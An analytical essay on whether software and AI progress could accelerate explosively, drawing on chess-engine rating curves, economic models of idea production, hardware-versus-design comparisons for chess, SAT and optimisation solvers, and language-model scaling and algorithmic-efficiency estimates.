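In a 2018 series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. For over 30 years, the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines were like chess, a machine's performance as a designer would grow only as the logarithm of its intelligence. If intelligence then grew at a rate proportional to that performance, it would reach about T log T after time T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten claimed only that machine design plausibly works this way, and that I. J. Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable.

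Readers objected that a straight line in Elo amounts to exponential improvement. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that a scale based on odds would show exponential improvement and predict the same results as Elo. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart. But officials wanted a convenient way to rank players, and their choice has no bearing on how much research a better designer gets done.

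Measuring performance in odds doesn't settle the matter in favour of the other side either, because the return on compute still varies widely. Kaufman suggested that doubling the speed roughly doubles the ratio of points scored, which would make the return close to proportional. This is true of the oldest Stockfish that Kominek tested, but only at the steepest part of its curve, where a doubling multiplies the odds by 1.8. For Stockfish 16 the highest multiplier is 6.3, and at the top of hippke's ladder it is only 1.08.

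Felten doesn't discuss the more important assumption in his calculation, that each unit of design performance adds a fixed *amount* to intelligence per year. Each unit could instead add a fixed *percentage*, as in Moore's law, where engineers double what they already have. The table shows how intelligence, I, would grow under each assumption if performance follows log I, as rating points do, or √I, as odds do when doubling I adds 60 points.

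| Design performance | Each unit adds a fixed amount | Each unit adds a fixed percentage |
|---|---|---|
| log I | About T log T | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| √I | Power law, as T² | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |

For example, the top right cell comes from dI/dt = kI log I. Dividing by I shows that log I grows exponentially, so I grows faster than exponentially. The same curve of chess performance is compatible with both near-linear growth and an explosion because, as in the 36-month calculation, the outcome depends on how much faster a better designer works and how much harder each improvement gets. Chess games don't measure either of these.

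Felten also predicted that chess ratings would soon level off on any scale. If a player makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves, about half its games contain no mistakes. It draws those games even against a perfect opponent, so it scores at least 25% and can be rated at most about 200 points below perfect play. Citing research by Ken Regan, Felten put perfect play at around 3600 and expected ratings to flatten within a few years. In 2020, a participant in the *Doubling of time control* thread reported a rating of about 3700 for Stockfish 12, though on a different rating list. The ceiling also depends on the test. Kominek now sees a limit near 4000 for his own set of openings and thinks 4500 is reasonable for more unbalanced ones.

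The same disagreement about units affects charts of current AI systems. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises in a roughly straight line, with the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which rises exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to the essay, it is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

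### Learned systems

Extra compute can improve a neural-network engine in two ways. The finished program can stay fixed and search for longer, as Leela did. In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that neural-network chess programs cope worse with slow hardware than classical ones do. Alternatively, developers can keep the training method fixed and use the extra compute to train a better network.

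In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, or 150 per doubling, then flattened near perfect play. Hex can't end in a draw, so both the steady rise and the plateau can occur without draws. Jones also found that training compute and search during the game can substitute for each other. A player with ten times as much training could search about fifteen times less and play equally well. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) also found power laws for Connect Four and Pentago, with strength measured in odds.

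For language models the usual measure is loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the word fragments (tokens) that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406/n^0.34 + 411/x^0.28

where n is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and x is the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is the part that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Training compute is roughly proportional to n times x. If developers divide it between the two in the best way, the removable part of the loss falls as compute^(−0.15), so each doubling cuts it by about 10%. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, refitted the data and obtained somewhat different constants, which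 imply about 12%.

These curves are smoother than those from the chess ladders, but loss is even less useful than chess strength for forecasting research. The formula does not predict how much a model improves at mathematics or programming when the removable part of its loss falls by a tenth. Developers now also spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) studied this stage using more than 400,000 hours of processor time and measured success on problems directly. Its curves are S-shaped against the logarithm of compute, like Kominek's for Stockfish. Some changes to the training method only let models reach the same ceiling with less compute, while others raised the ceiling.

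## How engineering effort accumulates into better programs

Charles Jones introduced the law of idea production in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Economists have since used it for computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software, including chess engines. The law is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

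The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A. On the right, I is the research effort at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace and whose value depends on the units.

If a new version of a program needs a quarter of the compute that a reference version needs for the same performance, its A is 4. Chess developers usually measure improvements in Elo points, so calculating A requires converting Elo gains into equivalent increases in compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for Stockfish by working out how much extra computing time would have produced the same Elo gain as each new version.

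*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring A for language models by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text. It reports that this amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months.

### What β and λ measure

β describes how fast further improvement gets harder. A household that wants to halve its heating bill can start by sealing the gaps around its windows, which takes an afternoon. To halve the bill again, it may have to insulate the walls. If β is 0.5, a given effort produces half as much percentage growth at A = 4 as it did at A = 1, and a tenth as much at A = 100. If β is 0, each further percentage gain costs the same amount of work forever.

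β can also be negative, because old ideas sometimes make new ones easier to find. A programmer who writes a good testing tool speeds up all later work. Economists call this "standing on shoulders" and the opposite effect "fishing out". β measures the balance between them.

λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Suppose somebody has lost a key in a cabinet with 100 drawers, and it takes a minute to search a drawer. One person can search them all in 100 minutes. If 100 people each pick a drawer at random and search for one minute, they cover only about 63 different drawers, because many of them pick the same one. Ten people would cover about 9.6. Going from ten people to a hundred therefore multiplies the useful work by 6.6 instead of 10, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.82.

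If the searchers agree beforehand who takes which drawer, λ rises to 1. Engineers can't always divide their work this way, because they may not know what the possible approaches are, and some tasks can't start until others have finished.

### Adding up the effort

To see how effort accumulates, multiply both sides of the law by A^β:

A^(β−1) dA/dt = θ I^λ

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Integrating from time 0, when A equals A0, gives

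A(t)^β = A0^β + βθ ∫ I^λ dt

So A^β acts as a stock of effort. Each unit of I^λ adds the same amount to it, whether engineers do the work early or late, and A is this stock raised to the power 1/β. (If β is 0, ln A takes the place of A^β/β.)

If λ = 1, the integral is the total number of hours worked, the input that Yudkowsky suggested for chess. If λ is below 1, the integral also depends on how many people work at the same time. The earlier comparison was between a hundred people working for one year and ten people working for ten. With λ = 0.5, the large team adds √100 × 1 = 10 units to the integral, while the small team adds √10 × 10 = 31.6. If both start from almost nothing and β is also 0.5, the small team's program ends up ten times as efficient, although it takes ten times as long to get there. Yudkowsky's view that working time scales better than headcount therefore means that λ is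 below 1.

How A grows depends on how effort changes over time. If effort is constant, the stock A^β grows by the same amount every year, and A eventually grows as t^(1/β). For example, if β = 0.5, A starts at 1 and a team adds 1 to the stock each year, then A reaches 4 after one year, 16 after three and 64 after seven. Each quadrupling takes twice as long as the one before.

If effort instead grows exponentially at rate g, then I^λ grows at rate λg, and after a while so does its integral. A^β therefore grows at rate λg, and A grows at rate

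(λ/β) × g = rg

where r is the returns to research effort. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6, so effort that grows by 10% a year makes A grow by 16% a year.

Only the ratio of λ to β affects this growth rate, so neither can be estimated separately from a long period of smooth exponential growth. Suppose effort and A have both been growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Both λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 fit this growth. If the project then stops hiring and effort stays constant, over the next ten years A triples when both parameters are 1 and quadruples when both are 0.5. Had the old trend continued, A would have grown 7.4-fold.

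Smooth data may not even show that the law has the right form. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an alternative in which the growth rate of A is θ ln(S), where S is the number of researchers. Extra researchers still bring diminishing returns, but past progress doesn't make new ideas harder to find. With a constant workforce, A grows exponentially forever under this equation, whereas under Jones's law with a positive β, A's percentage growth keeps slowing. Distinguishing the two laws requires data from a period in which effort stayed flat or changed abruptly.

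### From efficiency to rating

By the definition of A, a program with efficiency A on hardware of speed H plays as well as the reference program on hardware of speed A × H. If the reference program's rating rises by the same number of points with every doubling of compute, then

Elo = C ln(A × H) + constant

Suppose each doubling of compute adds 100 points, so that C = 100/ln 2, or about 144, and let β be 0.5. Doubling the effort stock A^β then quadruples A, which has the same effect as two doublings of compute. It therefore adds 200 points, compared with 100 for doubling the hardware speed.

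With a constant team and constant hardware, a program's rating therefore rises more and more slowly. Once the team has added much more than the program's initial stock, the rating gains 200 points each time the total working time doubles, for example between the second and fourth years and again between the fourth and eighth. For the rating to rise in a straight line, effort or hardware speed has to grow exponentially. If A doubles every year and hardware speed doubles every two years, the rating rises by 150 points a year.

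This is also why A has to be efficiency and not the Elo rating. Erdil and colleagues advise using the law for quantities that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. In the formula above, exponentially growing effort makes efficiency grow exponentially but the rating only linearly.

The weak point of the formula is C, because the gain per doubling shrinks at higher speeds. At the 24 points per doubling measured for Stockfish 8 at its fastest, quadrupling A would add 48 points instead of 200. Replacing C ln(A × H) with a measured curve only partly solves this, because newer versions of Stockfish gain more from each doubling than older ones did. A new version may then match its predecessor with half the compute in a fast game but a quarter in a slow one, so no single value of A describes it. The same is true of other software. Erdil and colleagues note that a new algorithm may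 save much more compute on large problems than on small ones.

### Design as a search for the best draw

The law is itself a summary of data. Its β might be a constant of nature, or it might hold only as long as something unobserved stays the same, as the −1 did in the Phillips curve example. We need a model of what engineers do to find out which.

In the simplest model, an engineer produces complete designs at random, tests each one and keeps the best. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a general result for this kind of search. After N attempts, the quality of the best design is near the level that only one design in N exceeds, apart from random variation. Progress therefore depends on how quickly designs become rarer as quality, x, rises. The table gives the level that one design in N exceeds for three distributions of x.

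| Distribution of design quality | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | The best grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | √(ln N) |
| Exponential: a share e^(−x) exceeds x | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | ln N |
| Pareto: a share x^(−2) exceeds x | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | √N |

The Pareto distribution reproduces the law of idea production. If a share x^(−b) of designs exceeds x, then A, the best of N attempts, grows as N^(1/b). So A^b grows in proportion to the number of attempts, which is the integrated law with β = b and λ = 1.

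For chess, whether the tail is exponential or Pareto depends on the units. Suppose the number of designs that reach a given rating halves with every extra 200 Elo points. The tail is then exponential in Elo, and the best rating grows as ln N. But if 100 points are equivalent to doubling compute, the same designs have a Pareto tail in efficiency, with b = 0.5. Doubling the number of attempts adds 200 points to the best rating and quadruples A, as in the earlier example.

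Another of Jones's results holds for any continuous distribution. After N independent attempts drawn from the same distribution, the next one has about a 1/N chance of setting a record. These chances add up to about 7.5 records in a thousand attempts and only about 14 in a million.

### Fewer successes for the same effort

The economist Samuel Kortum used this property to explain why American inventors were obtaining about as many patents per year as before, and productivity was growing no faster, even though research employment had risen sharply over forty years. In Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and an invention qualifies for a patent only if it beats the best existing technique. As the best technique improves, more and more draws fail.

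*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), the working paper behind the article, shows that the rate of patenting equals current research divided by the stock of all past research, whatever the shape of the distribution. If research effort grows by 4% a year, this ratio settles at 4%. Each product then gets a new patent every 25 years on average, even as the number of researchers keeps rising.

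The shape of the distribution affects the size of each improvement. For a constant rate of patenting to yield constant productivity growth, the average patent must bring the same percentage gain however good the existing technique is. Kortum proved that only the Pareto distribution gives this result. With b = 2, half of all improvements beat the old best by more than 41%, regardless of how good the old best was.

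*Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on Kortum's model, allows us to write the growth rate as a product:

growth of A = attempts per year × chance of success × average gain

The chance of success falls as A^(−b), and the average gain from a success is constant at 1/(b − 1). Multiplying the two gives the law of idea production again, but with a prediction for each factor. The law alone would be equally consistent with successes that stay frequent but get smaller.

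Patent counts no longer support these predictions as well as they did when Kortum wrote. Jones reports that American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. Including foreign inventors, the 2019 total was 390,000. Under Kortum's model, this rise should have increased economic growth about eightfold, which clearly hasn't happened. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. However, a separate count of breakthrough patents, which researchers identified by analysing patent texts, quadrupled between 1900 and 1980 and rose more than twentyfold over the century. This suggests that new ideas became more numerous and individually less important.

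Chess engines fit the simple version of the model even less well. With β = 0.5 and 100 Elo points per doubling of compute, the average successful design would beat the previous best by 289 points, and a million attempts would produce about 14 such jumps. Erdil and colleagues' chart of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 instead shows frequent updates, fairly steady improvement and one conspicuous jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a neural network. Engineers evidently don't discard the whole program and draw a new one at each attempt.

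### Recombining old ideas

One alternative is that engineers build new designs from parts of old ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to create better ones. Each successful variety can become a parent of others, so the number of possible crosses grows faster than the number of varieties. Ten varieties can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

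If researchers could try every cross without effort, ideas would produce more ideas at an accelerating pace, as in the law with a negative β. Weitzman argues that growth is limited instead by how many potential ideas people can turn into something usable. A larger stock of old ideas then eventually stops helping, and growth depends on the capacity to develop and test new ones. This result doesn't follow from the bare law, which combines having ideas and trying them out in the single quantity I.

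There is good evidence that inventors recombine existing technologies. According to a study Jones cites, new combinations accounted for about half of American patents in the 1800s and more than 75% in recent decades. Teng, an economist at Yale, gives the example of programmers who build new applications from reusable libraries.

Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. N ingredients that can each be included or left out give 2^N possible recipes, so 20 ingredients allow more than a million. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best of K recipes grows as ln K, which is proportional to N when K = 2^N. The best recipe therefore improves exponentially when the number of ingredients grows exponentially, even without a Pareto tail. The typical new record is only slightly better than the old one, so growth requires a rising flow of small improvements. This fits the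 recent patent data better than the constant flow of large improvements in Kortum's model.

One objection is that nobody can test 2^N recipes. Jones answers that most combinations may be like chicken ice cream, a comparison attributed to the economist George Akerlof. People can reject these without trying them. Jones also notes that chess grandmasters find good moves among an enormous number of possible continuations. I find this answer plausible for obviously bad combinations, but it relies on researchers' judgement for much of the explanation, and the model doesn't describe that judgement.

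Jones's model explains how ingredients turn into productivity, but it still assumes a law for how researchers add ingredients. That law has the same form as the original law, with its own λ for duplicated work and its own parameter for how past discoveries affect new ones.

### Parts that depend on each other

Many improvements to a program change only one part. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Running time fits this model because a program's total running time is the sum of the time it spends in each part.

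The components depend on each other. Changing one affects d components in all, itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise restore the old ones.

An attempt to improve a program is much less likely to succeed when its components depend on each other. Suppose new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each component currently costs 0.1. If a change affects only one component, it has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the cost. If it affects two, their new costs must add up to less than 0.2, and the chance falls to 1 in 50. With four components, it is about 1 in 940.

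As costs fall, success becomes rarer still. The total cost, c, declines according to

dc/dt = −K c^(γd+1)

where t counts attempts, K is a constant, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. (In the example with evenly spread costs, γ is 1.) Defining A as 1/c turns this into

dA/dt = K A^(1−γd)

which is the law of idea production with β = γd. So this model explains β as the difficulty of improving one part multiplied by the number of parts that each change disturbs. If γd = 3, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for manufactured products, although those studies usually count units produced instead of attempts.

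The total number of components doesn't affect β. A program with a thousand independent parts takes longer to start improving noticeably than one with ten, but eventually follows the same power law.

When some components affect more parts than others, the slowest component to improve determines the long-run rate. A component can also benefit from changes that start elsewhere, so McNerney and colleagues define its effective d as the smallest d among all the components whose changes affect it, including itself. The component with the highest effective d is the bottleneck, and they call that value the design complexity.

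The number of bottlenecks determines how smooth progress is. In one simulated design with seven components, four were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, one component improved much more slowly than the rest and came to account for most of the cost, so long periods without progress alternated with sudden large drops. Two technologies could therefore have the same β while one improves steadily and the other in jumps.

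These predictions are testable in principle. Engineers already draw up tables of which parts of a design affect which others, for car brakes for instance. For software, one could extract much of this information from the source code. Designs whose parts interact more should improve more slowly, and *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study of differences between technologies, reports that they do. Measuring γ separately is harder. If γ varies between technologies, one that improves slowly may have many interacting parts or just parts that are hard to improve.

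The model also gives a reason β might change. If programmers reorganise a program so that its parts interact less, d falls and later improvements become easier. Replacing a hand-written evaluation formula with a neural network might change γ or d in either direction, so a β fitted to one kind of chess engine may not apply to another. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that the exponents in the law are constant.

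### Starting from the current program

For software, the weakest assumption in these search models is that new attempts do not depend on the existing design. Programmers normally start from the current version, change a few lines and run a test. In Kortum's 1994 version, researchers keep drawing from the same distribution however much they have discovered. In McNerney and colleagues' model, each attempt draws a completely random new cost for a component, even if it already costs very little. They acknowledge that an intelligent designer would do better, and that basing attempts on the current design could change the model's predictions.

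The teaching note on Kortum's model shows how much this matters. If researchers learn from each success, so that the whole distribution of new ideas shifts upwards in proportion to A, the chance of success stays the same and constant effort produces exponential growth. β falls from b to 0, even though the shape of the distribution hasn't changed.

Programmers may be somewhere in between. If the distribution shifts up in proportion to A^φ, with φ between 0 and 1, the chance of success falls as A^(−b(1−φ)), so

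β = b(1 − φ)

For example, b = 50 and φ = 0.99 give β = 0.5. The average successful change then improves efficiency by 2%, or about 3 Elo points at 100 points per doubling. Gains of this size are much closer to how programmers work than gains of 289 points, but the law of idea production has the same β in both cases. We therefore can't infer how programmers search from β alone, and we can't predict β from a model of search without measuring how far each success improves the next round of ideas.

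λ is even less well explained. In the models of Kortum and of McNerney and colleagues, attempts simply add up, so a thousand attempts in one week count as much as a thousand in a year. This makes λ equal to 1. But if programmers learn from each result, those who work at the same time can't yet use each other's findings, and λ should be lower. The same learning that reduces β thus gives a reason for a λ below 1.

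The number of attempts also depends on the computing power available for test games. Epoch AI warns that software progress may depend on such experiments as well as on human thought. If we measure I by hours alone, we may credit the programmers with gains that came from having more machines.

The Stockfish project offers a way to examine some of this, because its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the engine play each other. If the average gain from a successful change stays the same while the share of changes that succeed falls, the share should fall as A^(−β), so with β = 0.5 it would halve each time A quadruples. If instead the share stays constant and the gains shrink, the engine could follow the same growth curve, but Kortum's account of why progress gets harder would be wrong for chess. The comparison works only if the developers don't change their standard for accepting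 changes, since a stricter standard would also reduce the share that passes.

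## Separating the effect of hardware from the effect of design

Yudkowsky's comparison of the chess programs Deep Rybka 3 and Deep Blue uses a figure for Deep Blue, 11.8 billion operations per second, that leaves out most of the machine's computing power. By that figure, Deep Rybka 3 ran on about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power. Its rating was some 500 Elo points higher, so better design seems to have overcome worse hardware.

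The number is close to the 11.38 billion given on IBM's own page, *Deep Blue*. An archived encyclopedia article, *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, traces the figure to LINPACK, a standard test in which supercomputers solve systems of linear equations. Deep Blue could run that test on its 30 general-purpose processors, but its 480 chess-only chips did nearly all the searching.

Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, estimated in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chip did for each position. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions per second, so its search was equivalent to up to 8 trillion operations per second, nearly 700 times Yudkowsky's figure.

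His figure for Rybka's computer, 2.4 billion, is doubtful too. It equals the processor's clock speed, but the processor has four cores, and each can complete several instructions per tick. At four instructions per tick on every core, the computer would run 38 billion instructions per second. By this count, Deep Blue had about 200 times as much computing power as Rybka's computer, not five times.

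The 8 trillion figure makes Rybka's design look even better than Yudkowsky claimed, but it measures the computation needed to imitate Deep Blue's chips in software, which no sensible programmer would do. Hsu chose algorithms that needed little circuitry, including some that would have been too slow in software. The chips contained the formula for scoring positions, so they were part of the program as well as the hardware. Nobody can run Rybka on them to see how much of the difference comes from design.

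### Four combinations

To separate the two causes, a tester needs an old and a new program, an old and a new computer, and a result for all four combinations. Deep Blue and Rybka supply only two. Here is an invented example in Elo points, where the new computer is 256 times as fast as the old one (eight doublings):

| | Old computer | New computer | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,400 | 400 |
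| New program | 2,200 | 3,000 | 800 |
| Gain from design | 200 | 600 | |

The main effect of each cause is its average gain, which is 600 points for hardware and 400 for design. These add up to the total rise of 1,000. The interaction is the difference between the two gains from hardware, 800 − 400 = 400, which is the same as the difference between the two gains from design.

Because hardware and design interact, the credit each receives depends on the order of the upgrades. If the owner buys the computer first, the computer adds 400 points and the program then adds 600. If the owner installs the program first, it adds only 200 and the computer then adds 800. Design's share of the credit is therefore either 60% or 20%, and there is no reason in the table to prefer either figure.

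In the formula Elo = C ln(A × H) + constant, algorithmic efficiency (A) and hardware speed (H) do not interact as long as C is constant. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a given improvement in one adds the same number of Elo points whatever the value of the other.

### Christiano's two matches

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure progress in chess programming in units of compute. His announcement, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposes two matches between an old engine and a new one:

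1. The old engine runs on its original hardware, and testers reduce the new engine's compute until the two are equally strong.
2. The new engine runs on modern hardware, and testers increase the old engine's compute until it catches up.

If the new program needed A times less compute than the old one to reach any given rating, both matches would give A, whatever the relation between compute and rating. But suppose that in the invented example the old program gains 50 points from every doubling of compute and the new one gains 100. The two matches then give different values for the same improvement in design. The new program can reach 2,000 with two fewer doublings than the old computer provides, which is a factor of 4. To reach 3,000, the old program needs twelve more doublings than the new computer provides, which is a factor of 4,096.

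Christiano expected a difference of this kind because programmers write for the computers they have. He distinguished three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The first match mostly leaves out this adaptation, while the second includes it. The first may understate progress, however, if nobody has since tried to write good engines for slow machines. Christiano wanted to separate the three causes to predict what a massive investment in software alone would achieve.

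Compute can also affect the comparison through the design, because an engine may contain endgame tables or a neural network that took far more computing to produce than earlier programmers had available. Christiano preferred to exclude these, since the test would otherwise credit programmers with the work of large computers. A participant in the discussion gave the example of KataGo, a neural-network engine for the board game Go. It reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search, which older engines can't do even on large clusters. The participant attributed most of this difference to hardware that made it practical to train networks.

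### What the chess tests found

After running modern engines on slow hardware, hippke tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He and Christiano both favoured Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but hippke could not connect that version to current testing software. He instead used Rebel 6.0, from a family of programs that won a world championship in 1992. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, with both given the same time on a modern computer.

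A result like this sets a lower limit on the gap. If Rebel's true draw rate were above about three games in a thousand, it would probably have drawn at least one. That rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,130 Elo points, so the true gap is probably at least that large and could be much larger.

He had more success with Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The Stockfish project's own tests, in which versions of the engine play each other, put the gap between them at 631 Elo points. An independent list that compares many engines puts it at 379. The self-test figure is two-thirds higher, a much bigger inflation than the roughly 15% in Osterlund's tests of speed alone.

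Over the same eight years, desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 closed 189 points of the gap with eight times the compute, and all of it with about 32 times.

From these results, hippke concluded that faster computers explain 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms 50–70%. He got the first range by dividing 189 by 631 and by 379. But the self-tests give both versions the same compute, so the 631 points don't include any gain from hardware, which should be added to get the total.

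Counting in doublings avoids this mistake. Better design contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and faster computers contributed a factor of eight, or three doublings. Design then accounts for five of the eight doublings, or 63% of the progress, which happens to fall within his range.

This calculation is valid only if the factor of 32 is the same at every speed. The tests can't confirm that, because they covered only games of 30 seconds or less and produced a single factor. The factor probably varies, because newer versions of Stockfish gain more from each doubling of speed than older ones did.

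### Solvers for logic problems

Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's prize objected that chess is a biased choice. People know its history well because it improved slowly and steadily for decades, while in other fields a single paper has sometimes cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude. It therefore helps to look at other software.

A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem. Out of 200 problems, the solvers in each group solved on average:

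| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. The other 70 problems, about half of the total gain, came from the interaction between hardware and solvers.

Even so, these averages don't prove that design and hardware work differently. The number of solved problems might depend only on the product A × H, rising slowly at first and then steeply once the solver has enough effective compute for the many problems of medium difficulty. A curve of that shape can pass through all four averages.

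The results for individual solvers are harder to explain this way. If only the product mattered, a solver that beats another on one computer would beat it on every computer. Yet on the old computer, Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems and siege, from 2003, solved 37. On the new one, siege solved 93 and Grasp solved 76. The three modern solvers also ranked in the opposite order on the two computers. Of the three, MapleSat19, which won a competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) and the fewest on the old one (77).

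Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed to MapleSat19's poor result. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the gain from newer hardware still depended on the search method when they ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style without special hardware tricks. His version of the older method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the one twenty years newer. The method that replaced it in the late 1990s records the cause of each dead end, so that the solver can avoid similar ones later. Knuth's version of that method solved 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

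### Solvers for planning problems

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) covers linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints, and mixed-integer programming, where some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.

In one study, old code ran about 20 times as fast on a new computer as on an old one. On the new computer, new solvers were about 9 times as fast as old ones on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer problems. Multiplying the hardware and solver speed-ups gives totals of about 180 and 1,000. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the combined speed-up for mixed-integer problems since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude.

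The new solvers don't run on the old computers, so one of the four combinations of solver and computer is missing. We can still calculate the total speed-up by multiplying the gain from moving the old solvers to new computers by the gain from then switching to the new solvers. But we can't calculate the interaction between hardware and design. Better design gave a 50-fold speed-up on a modern computer, and the gain may have been smaller on a computer from 2001.

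Better solver design helps most on hard problems, which is a reason to think its benefit depended partly on hardware. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of one solver. The newer version was on average 12 times as fast, but 528 times as fast on problems that had taken the older one more than 27 hours. In one of their own tests, the old solver on the old computer explored 28,354 branches in 32 hours. The new solver on the new computer needed one branch and finished in under three seconds, making it nearly 44,000 times as fast. On another problem, where both solvers explored hundreds of thousands of branches, the new combination was only 57 times as fast. Someone with a slow computer would rarely have attempted the hard problems, and so would have seen less of the improvement.

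The averages also leave out 149 problems that no old solver could finish within 24 hours. Koch and colleagues point out that a tester can produce any speed-up by including more such problems and allowing more time.

Some of the hardware gain depends on new software. Until somebody redesigns them, old solvers get almost no benefit from extra processor cores. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors. A test that runs old code on a new computer therefore measures only part of what the new hardware can do. The rest is counted as a software improvement when programmers later make use of it.

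### Language models

For language models, the relevant compute is training compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters usually apply such a figure equally to small and large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements the factor of 22,000 came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

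They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a total gain of 21.7. When they made all the changes at once, the gain was only 7.9. So even the gains from different design improvements don't simply multiply.

The gain from transformers turned out to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes and fitted the part of the loss that training can remove. If T is training compute, measured in operations, the results were

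transformer: 86.2 × T^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × T^(−0.067)

Setting the two equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute T. The transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

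A second improvement that depends on scale is a better division of compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice is much less efficient only when the compute budget is large.

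Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, the total gain is about 3,360:

| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | About 2.6 |

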